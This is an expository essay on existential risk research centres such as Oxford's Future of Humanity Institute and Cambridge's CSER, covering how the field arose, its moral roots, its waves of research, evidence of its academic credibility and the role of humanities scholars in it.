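# Academic credibility and the humanities in existential risk research centres

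## What existential risk research centres are and how they began

Existential risk research centres are university institutes and non-profit organisations that study how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Their researchers work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, volcanoes, asteroids and artificial intelligence (AI), and have given AI a growing share of their attention since about 2010. The centres are few and young, and the best known, which opened at Oxford in 2005, has already closed. People in the field often call their subject existential risk studies and usually date it from a single paper published in 2002.

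### What counts as an existential risk

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, wrote that paper. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car belongs to the mildest category. He called a risk existential if the harm would be global and nobody would recover. Such a risk, if it came to pass, would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

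Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential disaster. Bostrom's examples also include a repressive world government that no revolt could overthrow and that allows people only a small part of the good things they could otherwise have had, even if nobody dies. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could kill millions without being an existential disaster, because humanity as a whole could recover. Such a war would at most count as a global catastrophic risk, a wider category that covers risks of death or serious loss of well-being for a large share of humanity, including those that fall short of extinction.

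Researchers have not agreed on how much harm counts as a global catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office by two Cambridge researchers, traces the phrase "global catastrophic risk" to a book edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, which set the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation raised it to a tenth of the world's population, which today means some 800 million people, and a group of climate researchers has since proposed a quarter. Upper estimates of deaths from Covid-19 are around 20 million, twice the book's threshold but far below the two later ones.

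A risk in Bostrom's sense also depends on what people know at the time. Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the first test as an existential risk because, as far as people then knew, there was some chance of disaster. This is reasonable, since people have to decide with the knowledge they have. But it also means that if a feared disaster doesn't happen, that doesn't by itself show that anyone was wrong to call it a risk.

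### The moral and social movements around the idea

Anyone who says that something would curtail humanity's potential needs a view of what that potential is. Much of the dispute about the centres concerns where they got their view.

One source is total utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by the total well-being they add to the universe, so that creating more happy people is a gain, just as making existing people happier is. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field by two scholars who worked in it, illustrates the implications with figures that Bostrom published in 2003. If our supercluster of galaxies holds 10¹³ stars, and the region around an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there in every century. On this theory, the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of all these future people, rather than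 the deaths of the people now alive. Many philosophers reject this reasoning. Jan Narveson, for example, argued that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people.

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits by living far longer, thinking faster and perhaps becoming a different kind of being. Bostrom belonged to transhumanist circles from the 1990s, and the view shaped his 2002 classification of disasters. One of its four classes, the "crunch", covers any future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". Readers who don't want to become posthuman may find it odd that the classification includes this alongside nuclear war.

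Effective altruism is a younger movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape after 2009, when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its followers judge causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. At first they focused on malaria and other diseases of poverty, and later on factory farming as well. But some noticed that most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet, and concluded that the future should take priority.

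That conclusion is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people could still be born. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 500 million lives. The argument can appeal to people who are not utilitarians, though Beard and Torres report that most effective altruists lean that way. Longtermists also need not think AI is the most likely cause of disaster. Many chose to work on it because they judged that few others were doing so and that extra effort would achieve more there than in, say, nuclear security.

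### Warnings before there was a field

Novelists wrote about existential risk before scientists did. Mary Shelley imagined the death of all humanity but one man in 1826, and Samuel Butler wrote about dangerous machines in 1863. Scientists took up the subject in earnest only after the atomic bomb. In 1945 a group of researchers from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. Its first issue came out four months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes the founders' theory of change, which was that politicians act under public pressure and that education is the way to create it. To that end, the magazine put the Doomsday Clock on its cover in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, the wife of one of the scientists, drew it at seven minutes to midnight.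 The hands first moved in 1949, when the editor set them to three minutes after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. They moved to two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bombs.

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, with Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists, issued the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with laying groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Pugwash and Rotblat received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

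These people had already made their reputations elsewhere, while the later centres would have to build theirs. Sagan is a good example. In 1983 he and four colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities might block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". He chose to publicise the danger in a mass-circulation magazine before the paper appeared in *Science*. This was controversial, but it seems to have worked, since the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later named Sagan as a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation.

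Two books then widened the subject beyond nuclear weapons. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. It contains the fullest defence of the "doomsday argument", which infers humanity's prospects from our place in the order of births. Somewhere between 60 and 100 billion humans have lived so far. The argument treats you as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Using the upper figure, if the final total is 200 billion, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two. If the final total is 100 trillion, it is one in a thousand. Your early place is therefore 500 times likelier if the smaller total is correct, and on this reasoning you should shift your belief towards that total. Beard and Torres say that arguments of this type are widely accepted inside the field and met with scepticism outside it. This slightly oversimplifies the division,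 because Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that applying the doomsday argument to our actual situation would be a mistake.

The other book was *Our Final Century* (2003), by the cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of lasting the century. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value but drew scholarly and public attention to the subject.

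Bostrom's paper came out between Leslie's book and Rees's, either of which might otherwise be said to have begun the subject. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom called his paper a "beefed-up" version of a presentation at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology. He was then at Yale, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper after peer review. Earlier authors had mostly taken one danger at a time, but Bostrom considered them all together and asked whether each could permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Among the sudden extinctions, he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

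### The centres

In 2005 James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of it funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at first for three years. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first recruits, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, three salaried researchers besides the director and much work on the ethics of human enhancement, some of it under a European Union grant. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risk that helped turn scattered authors into a community. AI became a main subject only when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

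Others followed within a few years. In the table, the last column gives the position in 2025 for every centre that had not closed.

| Centre | Opened | Founders | Host | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | Seth Baum | Independent | Open |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | University of Cambridge | Open |
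| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Independent | Open |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Huw Price, Stephen Cave and others | University of Cambridge | Open |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Open |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | Hilary Greaves | University of Oxford | Closed |

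These dates are approximate. Beard and Torres give 2012 for CSER, while Sundaram and Mani, who work there, give 2011. The seven centres also differ in what they study. Greaves, a philosopher of physics who had moved into ethics, set up GPI to study how anyone should choose between good causes, and existential risk was one topic among several. The Leverhulme Centre and the Berkeley centre work on AI, and much of that work is unrelated to extinction.

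Sundaram and Mani list only four university institutes devoted mainly to existential or global catastrophic risk: FHI, CSER, a graduate school of "human survivability" at Kyoto University and a Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity at Peking University. Including the last two appears to conflict with their remark elsewhere in the review that Asia has no institution explicitly focused on such risks. They name another fourteen university institutes that study existential risk as one focus among others, including the Stockholm Resilience Centre and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Independent bodies include GCRI, FLI and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank with a Latin American outlook.

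A university centre gains credibility from its host's name but must follow its host's rules. FHI, for example, had to satisfy faculty from outside the institute who sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg says that this limited whom it could hire. An independent non-profit answers to its own board and its funders. It can move faster and speak more freely, but it lacks the credibility of a university's name.

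### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three "waves", each a set of concepts and practices. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their terms, what they value, how they classify risks and what methods they use.

The first wave of existential risk research is Bostrom's. Its values were transhumanist and utilitarian, and its method was to take one cause at a time and trace the chain of events from trigger to catastrophe. Beard and Torres say its main weakness is that most people, including academics, do not share transhumanists' goals and will think a field absurd if it seems to exist to pursue them.

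Effective altruism and longtermism entered the field with the second wave, and researchers no longer had to be transhumanists to join. They began to reason in expected value, which means multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord redefined an existential risk as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The effective altruism movement brought recruits and a great deal of money, and the field grew quickly.

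Members of the third wave largely came from or drew on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They study how shocks spread through fragile food, energy and political systems. They do not share one moral theory, and they tend to worry more about harm to living people than about how many people could live in the future.

The waves overlap. Many scholars have moved between them, and effective altruists with longtermist convictions may still have been the majority around 2020. This history is also written from the perspective of the third wave, in which its writers place themselves. Sundaram and Mani cite the same history but number the waves differently, counting the atomic scientists as the first and putting Bostrom in the second.

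The history also stops in 2020, before the two Oxford closures and the surge of public interest in AI. Émile Torres, who co-wrote it, published the essay "Against Longtermism" in 2021 and has since become one of the field's sharpest critics. The history is calm in tone and finds valuable insights in both longtermism and the systems approach, but it is not a guide to Torres's current views.

### The signs of academic credibility

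Academic credibility here means how willing scholars, universities, funders and officials outside a field are to treat its work as sound research. Nobody can measure this directly, but there is indirect evidence of it.

The clearest signs of academic credibility are a university host and permanent posts. A host shows that someone at the university once thought the subject worth supporting, and permanent posts show that the university intends to keep it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a university host but few permanent posts. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes staff on temporary contracts in an ugly office block. It also quotes a former assistant director, who said the philosophy faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other scholars cite.

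FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, a remarkable number for so small a group, though Sandberg admits that some may have been written more to satisfy a grant than to advance the subject. For the field as a whole, Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database up to 2024 and found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk", with a steep rise after about 2010. These totals include some papers that use "existential risk" loosely, for example about a threat to one industry. They also omit much of the field's output, which appears in reports, shared documents and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that such databases do not cover.

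Citations from other fields are better evidence than papers alone, because they come from people with no stake in the subject. But the citing work still has to be read, because it may misunderstand the result it cites. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation is one of the most cited results from researchers associated with FHI, and Sandberg says it is also widely misunderstood.

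Competitive grants are another sign of credibility, because applicants must persuade reviewers to choose them over others. Sandberg says that the funders who award these grants like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. Britain also has a national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades "impact case studies", the documents in which universities claim that their research has had effects outside academia.

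The sign of credibility that the centres most like to mention is governments' use of their work. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord at the UN General Assembly in 2021. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and the UN disaster office and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review. But officials can take up an idea because it is timely or well presented, and a line in a speech does not show that anyone checked the research behind it. Evidence of such checking has to come from outside assessors, meaning scholars who work for no existential risk centre and have judged a centre's claims, methods or public statements.

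People who have looked at these signs disagree about what they show. Those who built the centres hold that the field has earned its standing by opening up neglected questions and getting universities and governments to take them seriously. Reformers inside the field think the subject is sound but want it to draw on more methods and disciplines, and on more than one moral outlook. Critics, many of them in the humanities, see the field as an ideology that presents transhumanist and longtermist hopes as neutral research.

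## Which disciplines staff the centres, and what humanities scholars do there

Humanities scholars have helped to found and run the centres, though many of the critics also work in the humanities. A philosopher founded the first centre at Oxford, another philosopher helped to found CSER at Cambridge, and a historian later directed CSER. It is harder to establish how much of the research comes from humanities scholars. Publication counts give a rough answer for the whole field, and staff lists give a patchier one for the centres.

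### What the field publishes

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (*Earth System Dynamics*, 2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues made what they describe as the first systematic count. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. They found 3,437 documents, several times as many as Sundaram and Mani found in Scopus.

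Many of these documents had nothing to do with the end of humanity, so Jehn and colleagues sorted them using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents in the set cite it too. Two papers that both cite an obscure study of crop failure are therefore probably more closely linked by that reference than two that both cite Bostrom's widely cited 2002 article. A computer program then grouped the documents with the strongest links. About half had too little in common with the rest to join any group. The team read titles and abstracts from the groups and dropped any group that most members thought irrelevant, such as one about illnesses that threaten a single patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

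One cluster contains the field's founding texts, and the others cover AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnologies. AI is the largest subject, with about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues think this is because researchers had studied it for decades in a separate literature that doesn't use the new terms.

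Jehn and colleagues name economics, climate modelling, agriculture, psychology and philosophy among the fields involved, but they don't say how many papers came from each. The clusters are also a poor guide to discipline, because people from several disciplines can write on one subject. The AI cluster, for example, includes both lists of ways AI systems might fail and philosophical papers on whether digital minds would deserve moral consideration. Much of the transhumanism cluster is moral philosophy, including an argument by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu that if biological treatments could make people morally better, using them would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Others replied that such treatments would have to be voluntary, since they might otherwise open the way to totalitarian rule.

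The literature on existential risk grew from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Founding texts and work on governance made up most of it in the early years, but it then spread into subjects such as food security, so philosophers probably write a smaller share of the papers than they once did.

Their influence has lasted better. The three most prominent works, by citations and by OpenAlex's measure of relevance, are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the book he edited with Ćirković, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Two of these three authors are philosophers. Papers in most of the newer clusters still cite the founding texts, probably because their authors need a definition of existential or global catastrophic risk. This seems to me important to the dispute about the field, although someone can adopt a definition without adopting the moral theory of the person who wrote it.

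Two members of the team that made this count, Sundaram and Luke Kemp, have worked at CSER, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, funded the work. The code and data are public, so anyone can check the count, but the team judged which clusters were relevant. OpenAlex records an author's university but not the centre within it, so the count cannot show who works at CSER or worked at FHI.

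### Who works at the centres

FHI belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, though most of its later researchers were not philosophers. GPI, also at Oxford, brought philosophers together with economists and psychologists. CSER was founded by the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Price (2023) lists himself as a former academic director of two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre.

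CSER took on its first postdoctoral researchers in September 2015 and later grew to a full-time team of fourteen. Public sources only partly show their disciplines. An undated list by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, gives the names and job titles of eighteen people, including visitors and affiliates, but not their fields of training. One is an assistant professor working on health security, and another leads a project on food. The list also includes S. J. Beard, the philosopher who co-wrote the history of the field's three waves. The list shows that CSER is not a philosophy institute, but it doesn't give enough information to calculate what percentage of the staff comes from each discipline.

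In 2023 Cambridge set up the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now houses CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and a third centre, for "human-inspired" AI. The institute still listed CSER among its centres in May 2026.

CSER appointed a historian as its director in the same year. CSER (2023) announced in May that Matthew Connelly, a professor of international and global history at Columbia University, would take over in July. He had run a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats, and he led a project that uses data science to study state secrecy. His book *Fatal Misconception* (2008) is a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion". When it came out, experts were warning of famines, but birth rates have since fallen. CSER therefore chose a director who knew in some detail how a scientific alarm can go wrong.

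Connelly directed CSER from 2023 to 2025, according to Columbia University's staff page *Connelly, Matthew*, although a grant described on the Future of Life Institute's page *University of Cambridge* had helped CSER to fund the position for five years. His successor is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Amadae started in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Sonja Amadae*, and was still director in June 2026 on its later page, *Professor S. M. Amadae*. The earlier profile also calls Amadae a professor of international and global history. That was Connelly's title and it is missing from the later page, so it may be a leftover, and Amadae probably should not be counted among CSER's historians.

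### What humanities scholars do there

The University of Cambridge says in *Existential risk*, its own account of CSER's influence on policy, that the centre's research draws heavily on ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of science. It lists our obligations to future generations among the centre's research questions.

Beard works on that question. According to Hear This Idea's interview *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, much of the inspiration came from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the largest difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much larger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time.

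Seth Baum, a co-founder of GCRI, concluded that most measures against global catastrophes are worth taking for the sake of people alive now or in the near future, and that only some are justified purely by their benefits to people in the distant future. A government could therefore store food in case of a volcanic winter without deciding what it owes to people a million years from now. That question matters most when the interests of present and future people conflict, or when a measure is too expensive to justify by its near-term benefits.

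Philosophers of science work on how to study events that have never happened. Adrian Currie, who worked on this at CSER, argued that cautious science suits only problems whose solution researchers can already roughly guess. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a leading figure at the centre, also edited a collection of papers for the journal *Futures*. Many of the papers came from CSER's first conference, as they explain in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*.

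The "observation selection effect" is a good example of the difficulty. If asteroids often wiped out all complex life on planets like ours, anyone able to study the question would still be living on a planet where this hadn't happened, because the other planets would have nobody to study it. A long record without such a disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Ćirković, who wrote about this effect, is an astrophysicist, so philosophers don't do all the philosophical work in this field.

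Historians of ideas study how people came to think about human extinction. Thomas Moynihan, a historian with an Oxford doctorate, traces the idea from the eighteenth century in *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020). He is a research affiliate of CSER, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Thomas Moynihan*. People had long imagined the end of the world, but usually as a divine judgement that gave history a meaning, which extinction would not do. Many educated people had also assumed that nature would eventually replace whatever it lost, so that if humans vanished, they or beings like them would appear again. People could see extinction as a permanent loss that they had a reason to prevent only when that assumption weakened.

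Moynihan's history shows that the idea of human extinction depends on beliefs people have not always held. This is useful to know whatever one thinks of the centres, but it can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is.

The last kind of work is the study of stories. Beard and Torres's history, a chapter in the *Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), which Beard edited with Tom Hobson, partly covers speculative fiction writers who explored human extinction before the field existed. The chapter treats fiction mainly as a source of early ideas, a more limited use than a literary critic might make of it.

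Another reason to study stories is that people tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily think of an example. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so a film or novel may supply the example. Jehn and colleagues found several papers on this problem, including two on how science fiction shapes people's fears of AI. Other scholars study the stories that news media tell about AI. A vivid film might make an unlikely danger seem likely, while a serious danger that makes a dull story might get too little attention.

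### Who is missing

In the publication count, authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the work, and very few authors come from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About three-quarters of authors are men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific are women. The share of men is about 85% in the food security cluster and closest to half in the pandemic and biotechnology clusters. Software that guesses gender from names makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large.

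Jehn and colleagues were also surprised to find little work in the field on ecosystem collapse, which many scientists study without calling it a global catastrophic risk. These scientists may not want to join the field and may lose nothing by staying out, but researchers who want to compare all the threats to humanity need their results.

With AI, the main worry is that safety researchers and ethics researchers seldom work together, though they share a subject. Researchers in AI safety try to keep powerful systems under human control, and many trace their concerns to Bostrom. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that systems already cause, such as biased decisions, and draw more on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. If the two groups rarely meet, much of what humanities scholars know about AI may never reach the people working on its most extreme risks.

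Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept a paper if it contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and a language model judged it relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of these papers used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% both.

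Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If two groups of roughly equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half, so researchers strongly prefer to write with people in their own group. The two groups are also somewhat further apart than chance would put them. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer links, against 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random.

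Their claim that a handful of people hold the two camps together is less convincing. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, but with random labels the figure was 86.4%. Most of the pattern therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, and would appear however one divided the network. Also, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, so many researchers evidently take an interest in both subjects, even if they mostly write with people from one camp.

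In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated why so little work on AI safety and ethics involves studying people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. These are mostly social science methods, so the study bears only indirectly on the humanities. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, whom they recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 did "normative" work, a category that includes philosophers.

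The technical, social and governance researchers all valued research on people more than their current practice would suggest. Bo and colleagues also asked how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction. The social researchers preferred studies of people to technical methods such as automated tests. The technical researchers, who collaborated least with other disciplines, had a weaker preference for studies of people. Some of their doubts were about quality, since a badly designed experiment on people proves little. Others seem to have come from unfamiliarity, as when one technical researcher suggested that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate.

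Respondents rated lack of time as the worst practical obstacle, followed by lack of money and difficulty finding participants. One interviewee gave up a planned $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Junior researchers also depend on their supervisors' approval. One doctoral student described fitting social questions into a thesis while making it still look like ordinary AI research.

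The small number of normative researchers is perhaps the most relevant result for the humanities. Bo and colleagues looked for them among recent authors in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal, but still found only ten, too few for their statistical comparisons. Those ten rated a lack of collaborators a bigger obstacle than any other group did. This fits the idea that philosophers have trouble finding partners in AI research, but ten people from one recruitment drive aren't enough to establish it. The whole sample also leans towards people willing to attend a conference on both safety and ethics, who are probably more open to other disciplines than most.

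Neither study sampled the existential risk centres. Roytburg and Miller looked at computing conferences, where a historian or moral philosopher at CSER would have little reason to publish, and Bo and colleagues did not compare the centres with other employers. The studies therefore don't show that the 83% figure applies to CSER or that its staff share the technical researchers' doubts about interviews.

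The limited evidence on the centres' own literature suggests somewhat more mixing. In the publication count, papers on AI and extinction fell into the same cluster as papers on present harms because they cited many of the same works. But the search covered only papers that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, so it would have missed most of AI ethics. CSER also shares an institute with the Leverhulme Centre, much of whose work is about AI's current effects on society. This gives people from the two centres a chance to work together, and a count of their joint papers would show how often they do.

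## The view that the field has earned its standing

The centres' founders start from how much is at stake. A plague on the scale of the Black Death would be a disaster for everyone alive. If it also derailed civilisation, it would harm later generations, who have no vote in the decisions that put them at risk. The founders think somebody should study how this could happen and how to prevent it, which was hardly anyone's job before the centres opened. Astronomers studied asteroids and epidemiologists studied epidemics, but no discipline was responsible for working out which of these dangers could end humanity or what they had in common.

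The builders also say that they won acceptance in the ordinary way, by applying for grants, sending papers to refereed journals and submitting their work to Britain's national research assessment. In about four months around the end of 2019, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) published six peer-reviewed papers, on subjects from the ethics of human extinction to a mathematical model of the decline of the Western Roman Empire. On this view, the field earned its standing much as other fields did, so critics who accept the standing of those fields should accept this one's too.

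### How new fields win acceptance

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) compared new fields that became established in universities with those that failed to. They define a "scientific/intellectual movement" as a group of people who together pursue a research programme that others in their field resist. They argue that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas, and more likely to succeed if it has money, jobs, and places where its members can spend time with possible recruits. Its members also have to present their ideas in a way that connects with what other scholars already care about.

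CSER had high-status founders in Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. The economist Sir Partha Dasgupta chaired its management board. It is less clear which dominant ideas they opposed, since they complained mainly that academics had neglected a subject. Frickel and Gross allow for movements of that kind but expect them to meet resistance, and there is little sign of any at Cambridge. According to the *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, the University of Cambridge's own description of working conditions for the 2021 assessment, the philosophy faculty had made the development of CSER one of its four main research objectives in 2014. A university is unlikely to report internal disputes in such a document, but a faculty doesn't usually make a project an official objective if most of its members think it absurd.

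CSER gained money and space gradually. It began as a project inside Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, which housed its first staff from 2014. Two years later it moved into the same building as a group of conservation organisations, and it then extended their scientists' methods for spotting new threats early to existential risk. By about 2020 it employed almost twenty researchers. It had raised £1.8 million and then £1.3 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, £669,000 from the Isaac Newton Trust and £4.8 million from philanthropists, whose influence on the research is a separate dispute. Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had also developed the bid that brought Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

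This is a great deal of money for a centre that started in the humanities, but most researchers at the two centres still had contracts that were either fixed-term or "subject to funding". The university described their recruitment as "adventitious", because the centres hired whenever they found the money. Frickel and Gross treat institutional stability as something a movement acquires late, if at all, and CSER evidently hadn't acquired it yet.

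CSER had plenty of places to meet recruits. It held a weekly seminar and had hosted more than sixty visitors by the time of the assessment. Graduate students from philosophy and from the history and philosophy of science could become affiliates, and some later took research jobs at the centre. The University of Cambridge expected other junior researchers to return to their home disciplines and take "our 'message'" with them. Currie, for example, went on to a post at Exeter. This closely matches what Frickel and Gross describe. Cambridge has since added a master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which can give the field a regular supply of students that visitors and affiliates cannot.

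CSER's written evidence to a parliamentary committee examining how well Britain prepares for "extreme risks" is a good example of how the centre frames its ideas. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues adopted the committee's term. They reminded its members that pandemics had seemed remote to most people before 2020, as the climatic effects of a nuclear war may seem now. They argued that injustice between and within countries makes catastrophes more likely and harder to deal with. They quoted Bostrom's definition of existential risk but did not mention posthumanity, and they listed future generations as one of several groups who can't demand justice for themselves.

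They also gave the committee a way to analyse such a risk, which is to ask which system that humanity depends on is under threat, how the damage could spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, the disease attacks the human body, travellers carry it from country to country, and governments fail to notice or contain it in time. With this analysis, a government that cannot predict the next disease can still prepare to limit its spread.

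This framing may be sincere. Several people at CSER study fragile systems and global justice, and they told the committee about their own work. But written evidence is only a modest sign of standing, because anyone with relevant knowledge may submit it and a committee doesn't endorse it by publishing it.

CSER therefore meets most of Frickel and Gross's conditions, but the conditions are loose. FHI met most of the same conditions and still closed. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the Understanding Society blog, criticises the theory mainly for offering some generalisations about favourable circumstances while explaining little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular results.

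### Telling science from prophecy

A new field also has to persuade people that it is a science, or at least serious scholarship. Philosophers have long looked for a feature that all sciences, and only sciences, share. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable by evidence. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice. He found that they describe science in whatever way contrasts best with a particular rival. He called this "boundary-work" and argued that it helps scientists gain authority, money and jobs, and keep politicians out of their research.

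One of his examples is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, when British scientists had few paid posts. Tyndall was competing with the clergy, who claimed authority over natural events. In a national crisis, such as the cholera epidemic of 1866, the government would ask the Church of England to call for public prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the whole country would pray for the patients of one hospital, to compare death rates before and after, but nobody carried it out. He also competed with engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to many people to owe nothing to scientists. It helped him to stress that science is useful and rests on evidence when he was competing with the clergy, and that it is theoretical and goes deeper than a craft when he was competing with engineers. Both descriptions are partly true, so Tyndall could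 do boundary-work without lying.

Anyone who warns that humanity may be in danger of extinction can easily sound like a novelist or a preacher. Novelists wrote about human extinction before existential risk researchers did, and preachers have been predicting the end of the world for much longer.

CSER has mostly distinguished itself from novelists and prophets by describing its methods, without attacking either group directly. Avin and colleagues told Parliament about "scientifically-plausible" scenarios, and pointed to the extinction of other species as a reason to think that ours could also die out. Unlike novelists, who need only a disaster that readers can imagine, these researchers undertake to find out whether it could really happen. They also talk about risks that governments can reduce, whereas a prophet typically says what is going to happen. These differences are real, but a centre's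 researchers may not all work as it describes.

The University of Cambridge singles out structured expert elicitation as CSER's particular expertise. This is a set procedure for gathering experts' judgements, designed to limit their biases when data are scarce. One version that CSER uses is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Typically, each expert first looks into a question alone and writes down an estimate. The experts then compare their answers and discuss their reasons. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these, for example by averaging them. The estimates are private because people who hear a confident professor speak first tend to move towards the professor's number.

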